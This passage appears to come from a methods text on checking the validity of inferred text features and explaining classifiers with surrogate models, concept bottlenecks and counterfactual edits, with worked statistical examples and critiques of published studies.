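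A known-groups check compares texts that should differ in the feature being measured. Court judgments should score higher for formality than text messages, and complaints should score higher for anger than thank-you letters. Failing the check is strong evidence that a feature doesn't measure what its name says, but passing is only weak evidence that it does. Court judgments also have longer sentences than text messages, so a feature that really measured sentence length would pass the formality check too. A better check compares emails of similar length that the same people wrote to their bank and to a friend.

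Convergent validity means that different methods of measuring one construct agree. Discriminant validity means that measures of different constructs don't correlate more strongly than the constructs themselves do. Both are easiest to see in a table with at least two constructs and two methods, which the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959. The correlations below are invented:

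| Pair of scores | Supports validity | Methods measure themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Anger by lexicon, anger by LLM | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Formality by lexicon, formality by LLM | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Anger by lexicon, formality by lexicon | −0.20 | 0.55 |
| Anger by LLM, formality by LLM | −0.25 | −0.70 |
| Anger by lexicon, formality by LLM | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| Formality by lexicon, anger by LLM | −0.15 | −0.10 |

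In the middle column, the two anger scores agree, as do the two formality scores. Anger and formality have a weak negative correlation whichever methods produced the scores. Discriminant validity doesn't require a correlation of zero, and a weak negative one is believable here because angry people may write less formally.

In the right-hand column, scores from the same method correlate even when they have different names. The lexicon scores might correlate at 0.55 because both are raw counts that grow with text length. The LLM's scores might correlate at −0.70 because it treats any casual comment as rude. A regression on either pair would have little to do with anger or formality.

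Chen's study comes close to this design, with negativity and certainty as the constructs. It grouped 85 interviews with four commentators by month. Months with more negative keywords also had more certainty keywords, with correlations of about 0.7 to 0.9 for the four speakers. When an LLM labelled the texts instead, the correlations ranged from −0.51 to 0.21, and none was statistically significant. The keyword score for negativity also correlated at 0.8 to 0.9 with hedging, the opposite of certainty, which suggests that the keyword scores shared some influence other than the constructs they were meant to measure.

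Chen attributes the correlation between keyword scores to grim topics attracting emphatic words, but the paper's formula may be a simpler explanation. It divides a month's matches by the average length of an interview instead of the total length, so a month with five interviews scores about five times as high in every category as a month with one. All the keyword scores would then rise and fall together even if nobody's way of speaking changed. The LLM scores don't have this problem because they are shares of sentences. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the gap between the methods arises because keyword matching ignores context.

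### Sentiment tools against human labels

The most direct check is to compare inferred values with gold labels, which are careful human annotations of a sample. Van Atteveldt, van der Velden and Boukes (2021), in *The Validity of Sentiment Analysis*, did this for Dutch headlines about the economy. Their data, available as *ecosent*, has 6,322 rows of headlines coded as negative, neutral or positive, including a gold-standard test set. Trained coders and crowdworkers performed best, followed by machine learning. Machine learning, especially deep learning, did much better than the many word lists tested, none of which came close to acceptable validity.

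Language models have since narrowed the gap. Bisharat and Hean (2026), in *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI*, tested twelve tools on 2,264 sentences from financial news:

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Word lists: TextBlob, VADER, Loughran-McDonald | 54%, 57%, 64% |
| Four small open LLMs, without further training | 73% to 92% |
| FinBERT-Tone, a classifier trained for finance | 92% |
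| Four other finance classifiers | 97% to 99.9% |

About 61% of the sentences were neutral, so TextBlob and VADER did worse than a program that always answers "neutral". At least two of the classifiers in the last row were trained on the test sentences, which partly explains their near-perfect results. The fairer comparison is between FinBERT-Tone and Qwen 2.5, the best of the LLMs, and their results did not differ statistically significantly. The test was also easy, because Bisharat and Hean used only sentences on which all the human annotators had agreed, which left out the ambiguous ones.

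Trained classifiers may still be better than LLMs at detecting individual emotions. *Politics of Feelings* (2026) uses one to detect eight emotions in speeches from the US Congress, citing evidence from 2023 that such models can outperform LLMs at this task. The comparison would be worth repeating with a current LLM.

Bisharat and Hean also checked the tools against events outside the text by scoring 221 earnings announcements from 15 large American companies. Several tools' scores were related to whether earnings had beaten analysts' forecasts, but no tool's scores correlated significantly with the share price the next day.

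A null result like this could mean that the sentiment score is bad or that sentiment and the outcome are unrelated. Sentometrics, a repository for research on sentiment in economics, calls this a "joint hypothesis" problem. Here the outcome seems to be at least part of the reason, because companies write these announcements themselves and nearly always sound pleased, and share prices depend on what investors already expected. With 221 announcements, a correlation below about 0.13 would also not have been significant.

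### Positive words in unhappy counties

External evidence was much more informative in *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter* (Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues, 2020). The paper scored over a billion tweets from 2009 to 2015 and compared the results with 1.73 million answers to Gallup's well-being survey across 1,208 American counties.

The popular word lists for positive emotion correlated with life satisfaction in the wrong direction. Counties whose tweets contained more of LIWC's positive words had lower life satisfaction (a correlation of −0.21). The correlation was −0.27 for LabMT, a list of about 10,000 common words that people had rated for happiness. LIWC's negative words correlated in the expected direction, as did models trained on annotated sentences or survey answers.

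A few very common words were largely responsible for the negative correlations with happiness. "Lol", "love" and "good" made up about a quarter of LIWC's positive matches, and people in poorer and less happy counties used them more. "Lol" can signal flirting, sarcasm or sympathy as well as amusement. Removing these three words changed LIWC's correlation with happiness from −0.13 to 0.13, and removing 15 words from LabMT changed its correlation from −0.07 to 0.16. The improvement is modest, since a correlation of 0.13 accounts for less than 2% of the variation between counties. Jaidka and colleagues also chose which words to remove after seeing how they related to the survey, which favours the shortened lists.

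These results limit the claim by Wahle and colleagues that word counts are good enough for large collections. Errors may cancel out when measuring a trend over time, but not when comparing counties that use "lol" differently, even with a billion tweets. Among 2,321 individual Facebook users, LIWC's positive words had a tiny correlation with well-being (0.04), though in the expected direction. The World Happiness Report (2023) describes a later improvement, in which researchers average each person's tweets before averaging over a region. This keeps a few prolific accounts from dominating the score, but it wouldn't correct for regional differences in what a word means.

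The trained models have a different weakness. They can use words such as "mortgages" and "taxes", which are more common where people are better off. The best model, which learned to predict the survey results directly from county tweets, reached correlations of 0.51 to 0.64. Controlling for income and education removed much of the relationship for most methods. A score based on such words may predict a county's life satisfaction very well, but calling it "positive emotion" would be a mistake.

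### Errors that all the methods share

When a lexicon, a classifier and an LLM agree, they may all be making the same mistake. *Automatic Classifiers Underdetect Emotions Expressed by Men* (Smirnov, Aroyehun et al., 2026) looked for such mistakes in 1.7 million posts from TalkLife, a platform where users tag their own posts with a mood. It counted how often a tool called a post positive when the user had chosen a negative mood, or the reverse. For both positive and negative moods, every lexicon and trained classifier made this error more often on men's posts than on women's, and the LLMs tested showed the same pattern.

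Human labels may not reveal the problem either. Another dataset has 1,001 descriptions of emotional events with the emotion word removed. Annotators guessed the wrong emotion in 27.8% of their answers about men's texts and 23.6% of those about women's.

Unequal errors can create a difference between groups that feel the same. If a tool misses a share $e$ of women's emotional posts and $e + \Delta$ of men's, a group of women will appear more emotional than a group of men by the factor

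$$\frac{1-e}{1-(e+\Delta)}$$

For example, if a tool misses 40% of women's emotional posts and 50% of men's, women appear 20% more emotional than equally emotional men. This false difference was over 10% in nearly half of the combinations of tool and mood that Smirnov and colleagues examined, and it reached about 50%.

Whether these are errors depends on what the feature is meant to measure. A man who tags the post "see you all on Monday" as "sad" hasn't put his sadness into words, so a reader who labels the text neutral is right about the text. For a crisis service, the author's own mood is the better standard. For explaining how a classifier reacts to text, the emotion the text expresses is more relevant, so readers' labels are more suitable despite their biases.

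### New domains and languages

A feature that passes every check on one collection of texts can fail on another. The Loughran-McDonald list was a clear improvement for annual reports, but it classified only 64% of the financial news sentences correctly, though they were also about companies and money. Trained models can also lose accuracy on new text, but the loss is sometimes small. Jaidka and colleagues applied models trained on Facebook posts to tweets with sensible results, and a model built on tweets from 2012 and 2013 predicted well-being in 2015 and 2016 almost as well.

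Translating a lexicon introduces further errors. The Dutch word for a profit warning is "winstwaarschuwing", which begins with "winst", or profit. A program that looks for "winst" as a whole word will miss it, while one that looks for words beginning with "winst" will count it as good news. LLM annotators avoid this problem. Bisharat and Hean cite a 2026 study by Jang and Wu in which LLMs effectively analysed the sentiment of company reports in a language other than English.

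Each new domain and language still needs its own labelled sample, because otherwise a difference in error rates will look like a difference in the feature. Even 200 labelled texts are useful. If an annotator gets 90% of them right, its true accuracy is probably between about 86% and 94%. For a rare feature, the sample also needs enough positive cases to estimate what share of them the annotator finds.

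### The cue or the construct

All of these checks measure how well a feature matches the construct it is named after. A perfect match can be the wrong goal when the aim is to explain a model, because the model may react to a surface cue rather than to the construct.

Suppose a toxicity classifier's score is exactly $0.1 + 0.04w$, where $w$ is the number of anger words in the comment. If $w$ has a correlation of 0.6 with the anger that people perceive, a perfect measure of perceived anger explains $0.6^2$, or 36%, of the variation in the scores, while the word count explains all of it. The sentence "I was never angry with you" expresses no anger, but the classifier gives it 0.14 instead of 0.10 because it contains one anger word. A reader could predict this score from an explanation that names the word count, but not from one that names anger.

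The count is a poor measure of anger, so saying "scores rise with anger" would be misleading. The explanation is correct as long as it calls the feature "anger words", which the count measures perfectly.

To find out which of the two a model responds to, the analyst needs a measure of each, and texts on which they disagree. The average scores might look like this (invented) table:

| | Angry according to people | Not angry according to people |
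|---|---|---|
| Contains anger words | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| No anger words | 0.20 | 0.15 |

The words make a difference of 0.50 and the anger itself only 0.05. This result is preliminary, because comments in the four cells may differ in other ways, such as length. A large language model that recognises anger in any wording could show the opposite pattern, and a careful LLM annotator would then explain the model's behaviour better than a count of the words.

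The cue is the right feature to look for when the goal is to repair the classifier or predict its scores. A developer who knows that the classifier reacts to "killing" can add harmless sentences with that word to the training data. The cue is also a more reliable guide to the scores when the classifier is used on a new forum. If people there express their anger politely, anger would predict the scores less well, but each anger word would still add 0.04.

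A feature should measure the construct when the concern is whether the classifier does its job or how it treats people. For example, a moderator wants to know whether angry comments get high scores. A word count can't show this, because it misses "You people make me sick" just as the classifier does. Comparing the classifier with human raters also requires a measure of anger, since the raters presumably respond to what a comment means.

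Readers will tend to assume that a feature called "anger words" measures anger, whatever the analyst intended. Printing its ten most frequent matches next to the coefficient makes it hard to miss that the feature only counts words, especially if one of them is "critical", which can also mean "important".

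## Fitting a simple model to the outputs of a complex one

After measuring and checking a set of features, an analyst usually fits a simple surrogate model to the outputs of the model being explained. The style-control regression on Chatbot Arena, for example, is a surrogate for the site's voters.

### The procedure

The analyst starts with texts like those the explained model handles in practice, and has the model's output and the feature values for each. Scores are more useful outputs than labels, because comments scored at 0.51 and 0.99 may both get the label "toxic". Three steps remain:

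1. The analyst sets some of the texts aside for testing, keeping texts by the same author together.
2. The surrogate learns to predict the outputs from the features. The correct labels play no part in this, since the surrogate has to imitate the explained model's mistakes as well.
3. The analyst measures fidelity on the test texts and only then reads the coefficients or rules.

For labels, fidelity is the rate of agreement. For scores, the usual measure is

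$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \left(f(x_i) - g(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i \left(f(x_i) - \bar f\right)^2}$$

where $g(x_i)$ is the surrogate's prediction and $\bar f$ is the average score. A perfect copy gets 1, and a surrogate that always predicts the average gets 0. On test texts the value can even be negative, which usually means that the surrogate has learned chance patterns.

A coefficient can be highly significant in a surrogate that explains almost none of the variation in its target. Suppose an analyst fits the running example to 10,000 comments and finds that each anger word adds 0.04 to the toxicity score. The scores have a standard deviation of 0.30, and the number of anger words has a standard deviation of 0.4. The standard error of the coefficient is then about 0.0075, so the coefficient is more than five standard errors from zero, which would happen by chance less than once in a million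 times. But $R^2$ is only $(0.04 \times 0.4 / 0.30)^2$, or 0.3%. The relationship exists, but using it to predict the score of a new comment would be hardly more accurate than guessing the average. Adding more comments would shrink the standard error but leave $R^2$ about the same.

Low fidelity can have several causes. If a more flexible model, such as a large set of decision trees, predicts the scores much better from the same features, the surrogate has the wrong form. For example, anger might matter only in short comments. If the flexible model does badly too, the features are probably incomplete or badly measured. The model being explained may also give different outputs for the same text. If its scores from two runs correlate at 0.8, no surrogate can reach an $R^2$ above 0.8 for a single run.

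### Rules built on groups of words

Small decision trees are easy to read, but they work poorly on text because most words are rare. A rule about the word "moron" covers very few comments, so a tree built on single words may need hundreds of rules to imitate a classifier. In *Metafeatures-based Rule-Extraction for Classifiers on Behavioral and Textual Data*, Ramon, Martens and colleagues (2020) tested whether groups of words work better. Two of their nine datasets contained text (tweets about airlines and newsgroup posts), and the others recorded behaviour such as Facebook likes. They mainly explained logistic regressions, which are hard to read when they have thousands of coefficients.

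Ramon and colleagues used a program to find sets of words that tend to occur together, with each word assigned to one set. They call these sets metafeatures. A metafeature's value for a text is roughly the share of the text's words that belong to it, so the metafeatures resemble an automatically compiled lexicon. The researchers then trained trees with at most 32 rules to predict the classifier's labels.

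The trees built on groups had higher fidelity on eight of the nine datasets, by 6 points on average. Most of that came from two behavioural datasets, with gains of 20 and 17 points. The text datasets showed almost no difference:

| Classifier | Fidelity of always answering "no" | Fidelity, single words | Fidelity, word groups | F-score, single words | F-score, word groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
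| Is the tweet positive? | about 84% | 90.5% | 90.8% | 64.0 | 65.5 |
| Is the post about atheism? | about 96% | 96.4% | 96.1% | 32.7 | 27.7 |

The F-score is a better measure here because it ignores texts that both the tree and the classifier label "no". It combines precision $P$, the share of the tree's positive labels that the classifier also gave, with recall $R$, the share of the classifier's positive labels that the tree reproduced:

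$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

A tree that always outputs "no" gets an F-score of 0. The F-scores for the atheism classifier are low, so neither tree explains well when the classifier outputs "yes", despite a fidelity of 96%.

Ramon and colleagues also fitted the trees to ten random resamples of the training data and compared the features each tree used. On the two text datasets, the average overlap (the number of features in both trees divided by the number in either) was 33% and 26% for words but 18% and 16% for word groups, partly because the program formed new groups for each resample. Categories that people had written in advance were more stable. For Facebook likes, the overlap rose from 12% with single pages to 50% with such categories, and fidelity rose from 75% to 78%. In a dataset on films, however, such categories lowered fidelity from 76% to 71%.

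This is weak evidence in favour of high-level features for text. The study also tested them only indirectly, because words that occur together don't necessarily share a meaning, and Ramon and colleagues assumed that people would understand the groups.

On data from a dating site, a small decision tree predicted the correct answers with 94% accuracy, compared with 83% for the model it was supposed to explain. An analyst should therefore first check whether a simple model could replace the complex one.

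The explained model can be unstable too. Bogaert and colleagues found that their retrained classifiers were equally accurate but seemed to rely on different words. They argue that explaining only one of several such models is not enough. A developer who retrains a classifier every month should refit the surrogate each time, even if the accuracy stays the same.

### What makes a speaker sound as if they have dementia

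Peled-Cohen and colleagues carried out the whole procedure with high-level features to find out what makes people and language models suspect dementia. They used 514 transcribed descriptions of a clinical test drawing in which two children steal cookies while their mother washes dishes at an overflowing sink. Speakers diagnosed with dementia or milder cognitive impairment gave 283 of the descriptions.

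The judges were 27 people and three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all since superseded). The people were aged 22 to 36 and mostly students, and none were native English speakers. Ten of them judged each description, and their majority view counted as one judgement. The majority view of the three models also counted as one judgement.

The researchers wrote 38 yes-or-no questions with a neurologist and a neuropsychologist. They wanted features that match an ordinary reader's impressions, so they asked, for example, whether the speaker focuses on actions rather than objects, instead of computing the ratio of nouns to verbs. GPT-4o answered all the questions for all the descriptions. Three people labelled ten descriptions to check its answers. In the Alternative Annotator Test, GPT-4o's answers had an estimated 90% probability of being at least as good as a person's, compared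 with 83% for Gemini and 70% for Llama. But a rare feature that occurs in 5% of descriptions would be missing from all ten about 60% of the time, and the check then couldn't show whether GPT-4o can recognise it.

After dropping five features that GPT-4o had found in fewer than 5% of the descriptions, they fitted separate logistic regressions to the people's judgements, the language models' judgements and the diagnoses. They measured the fit with McFadden's $R^2$:

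$$R^2_{\text{McF}} = 1 - \frac{\ln L_{\text{features}}}{\ln L_{\text{none}}}$$

$L$ is the probability that a regression, fitted with or without the features, gives to the observed labels. Values of this measure tend to be lower than those of the ordinary $R^2$, and 0.2 to 0.4 counts as a strong fit.

| Outcome | McFadden's $R^2$ | Significant features | Accuracy in cross-validation | Always giving the more common answer |
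|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models' judgement | 0.527 | 13 | 84% | about 58% |
| Diagnosis | 0.209 | 8 | 67% | 55% |
| People's judgement | 0.058 | 4 | 60% | about 56% |

The last column follows from the error rates the paper reports. The regression for people has four significant coefficients, yet its predictions of their judgements are only about four percentage points more accurate than always answering "healthy".

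Exponentiating a coefficient gives an odds ratio, which is easier to interpret. In the regression for language models, disfluencies (excessive fillers, restarts and abandoned sentences) have a coefficient of 2.16, and $e^{2.16}$ is about 8.7. The odds that the language models answer "dementia" are therefore about 8.7 times as high for a description with disfluencies as for one without them, if the other features are the same. The paper describes this as the language models being about nine times more likely to answer "dementia" than "healthy", which is a different claim. For example, if the probability of "dementia" is 5% without disfluencies, it rises to only 31% with them, so "healthy" is still the more likely answer. The estimate is also imprecise, because the coefficient's standard error of 0.577 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2.8 to 27 for the odds ratio.

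These are some of the significant odds ratios, where values above 1 point to dementia:

| Feature | Language models | Diagnosis | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague language ("the thing there") | 19 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Disfluencies | 8.7 | – | – |
| Lightheartedness | 2.3 | 2.5 | – |
| Short sentences | – | 1.8 | 0.56 |
| Mentions the mother | – | 0.23 | 0.47 |
| Mentions the girl | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
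| Mentions the weather or season | – | 0.21 | – |

Most interestingly, short sentences were more common among speakers with a diagnosis but made laypeople think the speaker was healthy. Peled-Cohen and colleagues describe this as a disagreement between laypeople and clinicians. But the clinicians had much more information than a description of a drawing, so the regression shows only how the two groups of speakers differed, not which cues the clinicians used.

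The paper also concludes that people rely on a few simple cues, while language models use a richer set. The low fidelity makes this doubtful. People often disagreed with each other (a kappa of 0.28, compared with 0.47 for the language models), and random disagreement pulls logistic coefficients towards zero, so fewer reach significance. People may also use the same cue in opposite ways. Some judges said that a detailed description sounded healthy, while others took detail as a sign of impairment, and these differences can cancel out in a majority vote. Fitting a regression for each judge, or for groups of similar judges, would help to show whether people use a narrow or a varied set of cues.

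Of the 18 judges who described what they had noticed, ten mentioned repetition and seven mentioned disfluencies. Neither feature was significant in the regression, and Peled-Cohen and colleagues suggest that people may not rely on the cues they think they do. The study doesn't show this, though, because a regression that explains so little can easily miss a cue that some of the judges used.

### Selected, correlated and omitted features

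The study used stepwise regression, which adds or removes features one at a time to keep only the useful ones. This gives a short list, but the usual p-values are too small because they don't account for the search. A Bonferroni correction for the 33 remaining features lowers the significance threshold to 0.15%. Six of the 13 features for language models and four of the eight for diagnoses meet it, but none of the four for people does.

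The researchers fitted the regressions to all 514 descriptions, so the values of McFadden's $R^2$ don't measure how well the regressions would do on new ones. The accuracies come from cross-validation, which tested each regression on descriptions it had not been fitted to, and the researchers sensibly kept all descriptions by one patient in the same fold. But they chose the features using the full data, so even these accuracies are probably too high. They could have avoided this by repeating the feature selection within each round of cross-validation.

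Correlated features make coefficients harder to estimate. If two features correlate at $r$, the standard error of each coefficient in a linear regression grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-r^2}}$$

compared with uncorrelated features. At a correlation of 0.9, the standard errors are 2.3 times as large. Stepwise selection may then keep one of the features and drop the other because of small accidents in the data. In the dementia study, separate questions asked whether the speaker guessed at the thoughts of the boy, the girl and the mother, and the answers were somewhat correlated. The regression for language models kept only the question about the boy, which is little reason to believe that guesses about the girl didn't matter.

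A coefficient can also be misleading when two features overlap. In the regression for diagnoses, reasonable speculation about the scene has a coefficient of 0.724, so it seems to be a sign of dementia. But GPT-4o's instructions gave "it's a nice day outside" as an example of such speculation, and that remark also mentions the weather, which has a coefficient of −1.567. The two coefficients add up to −0.843, which lowers the odds of a diagnosis by more than half. The positive coefficient therefore describes only speculation that isn't about the weather.

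Omitted features can distort the result even more, and the most obvious one here is length. None of the 38 questions measures how long a description is, although three judges mentioned length as a cue. Longer descriptions are more likely to mention the girl, the mother and the weather. If people think short descriptions sound impaired, the regression will attribute part of that effect to the absence of whichever characters the short ones leave out.

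Leaving a feature out of a linear regression doesn't bias the other coefficients if it is uncorrelated with the remaining features. This isn't true of logistic regression. Suppose a cue adds 1 to the log-odds of "dementia", and an unmeasured feature unrelated to the cue means that, without the cue, half of the texts have log-odds of −2 and the other half have log-odds of 2. The cue raises the probability from 12% to 27% in the first half and from 88% to 95% in the second. The average probability rises from 50% to 61%, which corresponds to a coefficient of 0.45 instead of 1.

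The odds ratio for vague language is 19 for language models and 1.8 for people, but the regression for people leaves much more unexplained, which shrinks its coefficients. The ratios therefore don't mean that language models give this cue ten times as much weight as people do. A fairer comparison would calculate how much the predicted probability changes, on average, when the cue is present. A regression on existing texts can't show by itself whether changing the speaker's words would change the judgement.

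### Error analysis by feature

Features can also show where a model goes wrong. The simplest method is to sort the test texts into groups by one feature and compare the model's accuracy across the groups. In 2020 Jinlan Fu, Pengfei Liu and Graham Neubig did this for programs that recognise names in text, grouping the names by properties such as their length.

For example, a toxicity classifier that is 90% accurate on 1,000 comments might get 95% of 500 short comments right, 90% of 300 medium ones and 77.5% of 200 long ones. The margin of error for the long comments is about six points, so the drop is probably real. The cause could still be something other than length, such as a mix of topics in long comments or less careful labelling. A logistic regression that predicts errors from several features at once can test some of these possibilities.

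Grouping examples by their correct label is also useful. Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge credit risk from applicants' financial records, converted to text. It was right about 50.7% of the time on a balanced test set, which is suspiciously close to the 50% expected from guessing. They warn that such a figure can hide a failure. The breakdown by label shows that the model called most applicants risky, so it recognised 80% to 84% of risky applicants but only 14% to 26% of safe ones.

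Searching many groups will always turn up some with low accuracy. With 33 yes-or-no features, there are 528 pairs and four combinations of answers for each pair, which makes 2,112 groups. If each group had 50 texts and the model were 90% accurate everywhere, chance alone would produce about 50 groups with an accuracy of 80% or less. An analyst who finds such a group should collect new texts of that kind before trying to explain the low accuracy.

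Studying only the errors is also risky. Peled-Cohen and colleagues fitted a further regression to the 121 descriptions on which people disagreed with both the language models and the diagnosis. People normally treat vague language as a sign of dementia, but in this subset it predicted the answer "healthy", and the researchers concluded that people use this cue inconsistently. However, selecting the texts this way would produce the reversal anyway. Because there are only two possible answers, people's answer in this subset is always the opposite of the diagnosis. Vague language is more common among speakers diagnosed with dementia, so it would have seemed to make people answer "healthy" even if they had answered at random. Comparing people's errors with their correct answers, separately for speakers with and without dementia, would avoid the problem.

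### Models that must predict through named features

A developer can avoid the problem of low fidelity by building a model that has no other route from text to prediction than the named features. This is called a concept bottleneck model. It has two parts:

$$x \xrightarrow{\ \phi\ } c \xrightarrow{\ \psi\ } y$$

The first part, $\phi$, turns the text into feature values $c$, and the second part, $\psi$, predicts the label from those values alone. If $\psi$ is a logistic regression, its coefficients describe exactly how the features determine the prediction. $\phi$ can be an LLM annotator.

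The main risk is that a short list of features leaves out something important and makes the model less accurate. Butler and colleagues therefore let the list evolve:

1. A language model proposes ten yes-or-no features after seeing the labels and some examples.
2. The language model answers the ten questions for every training text, and a logistic regression learns to predict the label from the answers.
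3. A program works out which classes the regression confuses, how often each feature occurs in each class and how much accuracy falls when a feature is removed.
4. The language model sees these results, keeps the most useful features and proposes replacements for the rest.
5. The new list replaces the old one only if it does better in cross-validation. The program goes through steps 2 to 5 up to 15 times.

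The accuracies on test texts were as follows:

| Task | Weighted word counts | Features proposed once | Evolved features | Asking the LLM for the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news item (4 classes) | 80.0% | 82.7% | 81.3% | 89.7% |
| Emotion in an online comment (7 classes) | 31.3% | 34.7% | 41.0% | 38.7% |
| Credit risk (2 classes) | 62.3% | 65.3% | 69.0% | 50.7% |

Each figure is an average over three test sets of about 100 texts, so differences of a few points could be due to chance, though the eight-point loss on news topics is less likely to be. The credit task also provides little evidence about text, because features such as "fewer than 15 satisfactory trades" are thresholds that a program could check in the original table without a language model.

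The evolved features for emotions resemble word lists. One is "Contains positive outcome or satisfaction markers: works, good, great, nice, love". The instructions specified concrete features and ruled out subjective judgement. This makes the answers easy to check but loses some of the advantage an LLM annotator has over a lexicon.

A bottleneck model replaces an opaque classifier instead of explaining it. But the same search could produce a surrogate for an existing classifier if the analyst used that classifier's outputs in place of the correct labels.

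### Information that leaks past the names

The coefficients of a bottleneck model are only as informative as the names of its features. A feature's value can carry information that its name doesn't cover, which researchers call concept leakage.

Suppose a developer trains both parts of a toxicity model together, with anger as the only feature. The first part gives angry comments an anger score of 0.9 if they mention a social group and 0.6 if they don't. Both scores are above 0.5, so the model appears to recognise anger perfectly in a test that uses 0.5 as the cutoff. If the second part computes the log-odds of "toxic" as 10 times the anger score minus 7.5, the probability of "toxic" is 82% for angry comments that mention a social group and 18% for those that don't. The mention of a social group therefore determines whether the model classifies an angry comment as toxic, even though the explanation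 refers only to anger.

Rounding the scores to yes or no, as Butler and colleagues do, closes this route for leakage, but some can remain, for example through the halo effect. If an annotator finds threats in any unpleasant comment, its answers may predict toxicity better than the actual presence of threats would, and a search that selects questions for accuracy will favour the one about threats. Butler and colleagues therefore advise checking the annotator's answers separately from the accuracy of the final predictions.

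Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, apply the bottleneck to a model that generates text. Their company, Guide Labs, first had a language model tag 44 million passages and condensed the tags into more than 33,000 concepts, including topics, tones and purposes. It then trained an annotator to label over a trillion tokens with these concepts, and used the labelled text to train Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. For each possible output token $y$, the model's score is a sum:

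$$\ell_y = \sum_c \phi_c(y) + \rho(y)$$

Here $\phi_c(y)$ is the contribution of concept $c$, and the remainder $\rho(y)$ covers everything that the named concepts don't. The remainder is necessary because no list of concepts covers all of language, but it also lets the model fit the score without relying on the concepts. If the score is 10 and the remainder contributes 9, the equation still holds exactly but explains very little. Madsen and colleagues call this residual domination, and their training procedure penalises it.

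The company that built Steerling-8B reports that the model comes within about 10% of the average benchmark results of open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power. In its experiments, the penalty for adding concepts did not grow with the size of the training run, and more of the prediction went through named concepts in larger runs. If this holds up, it weakens the common assumption that interpretable models must fall further behind as models grow. But the company produced this evidence itself, using measures it chose.

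The quality of the concept labels also matters. The researchers counted a label as correct if a judge rated its relevance at least 2 out of 5, meaning that the concept was at least minimally present in the passage. The sum is exact only for the last step of the computation, and a large neural network still computes how strongly each concept is active. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. The calculated contribution would correctly predict the effect of turning the concept down, but a reader who saw only the name would not know that gender had influenced the output.

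## Testing whether a feature changes the model's output

A surrogate built on anger can predict a toxicity classifier's outputs well even if the classifier responds only to swear words. In this invented sample of 1,000 comments, most of the angry ones contain a swear word:

| | Angry comments | Flagged | Calm comments | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a swear word | 300 | 240 (80%) | 50 | 40 (80%) |
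| Without a swear word | 100 | 10 (10%) | 550 | 55 (10%) |
| All | 400 | 250 (63%) | 600 | 95 (16%) |

The classifier flags angry comments about four times as often as calm ones, so a regression on anger alone would find a strong relationship. But anger makes no difference among comments with a swear word, or among comments without one. If someone made an angry comment calmer but kept its swear word, the classifier would be just as likely to flag it.

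Adding swear words to the regression as a variable would reveal this, but a more direct test is to change the anger in a comment, run the classifier again and compare the outputs. This test doesn't require a complete list of the other features, as long as the edit doesn't change them.

*Explaining Language Model Predictions with High-Impact Concepts* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses a film review that begins "The film is a hot mess!" to illustrate how a feature can be typical of a class without affecting the model's output. A method that looks for features typical of negative reviews may pick out the weather, because "hot" often occurs next to "mess". In this illustration, removing the weather from the review leaves the probability of "negative" at 90%, while removing the directing lowers it to 60%.

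### Average and individual effects

The individual concept effect is the change in the explained model's output when one feature of one text changes from $c$ to $c'$:

$$\text{ICaCE}_f(x, c \to c') = f(x^{c \to c'}) - f(x)$$

Here $x^{c \to c'}$ is the counterfactual, the text as it would have been with the other value. The average concept effect is the corresponding difference over all texts:

$$\text{CaCE}_f(c \to c') = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C = c')] - \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid do(C = c)]$$

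The notation $do(C = c')$ means setting the feature to $c'$ instead of selecting texts that already have that value. In the table, comparing angry comments with calm ones gives a difference of 47 percentage points, but changing the anger while keeping the swear words the same gives a difference of zero. An average effect of zero can also hide large effects on individual texts. If formal wording raises half of the scores by 0.3 and lowers the other half by 0.3, the average effect is zero even though every score changes.

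"Holding the rest fixed" may or may not include mediators, which are features that the tested feature influences and that carry some of its effect. For example, swearing is a mediator if people swear because they are angry. The direct effect of anger excludes its influence through swearing and is zero in the table. The total effect includes that influence, and would be 47 points if anger were the only reason why angry comments contain more swear words. A confounder influences both the feature and the rest of the text, as an author's age might influence both slang and choice of topic. An edit should always keep confounders fixed, but it should keep mediators fixed only when measuring the direct effect. The direct effect of anger is more useful for predicting how the classifier will respond to an edited comment, while the total effect is more useful for predicting what happens when users get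 angrier.

### Editing, matching and erasing

The most careful way to get a counterfactual is to have a person write it. The editor receives a text and a goal, such as making the service sound bad without changing what the text says about the food. This method relies little on inferred features, because people decide what to change and other people can check the result. But failed edits or mistaken checks shrink the estimated effect. If the true effect is 0.30 and a tenth of the edits leave the feature unchanged, the estimated average is 0.27.

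A language model can write counterfactuals much more cheaply than people can. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) prompted one to change a single concept in a text and keep the confounders as they were. The inferred feature usually determines which change to request. If an annotator has wrongly labelled a calm comment as angry, there is no anger for the language model to remove, so the output of the model being tested hardly changes.

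Language models also tend to make changes that nobody requested. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) corrects for this when explaining reward models by rewriting each text twice. Suppose the first rewrite makes an impolite answer polite but also fixes its typos, and the reward rises by 0.5, of which 0.2 comes from fixing the typos. The second rewrite makes the polite version impolite again, still without typos. The rewards for the two rewrites therefore differ by 0.3, which is the effect of politeness. This works if both rewrites introduce the same incidental changes.

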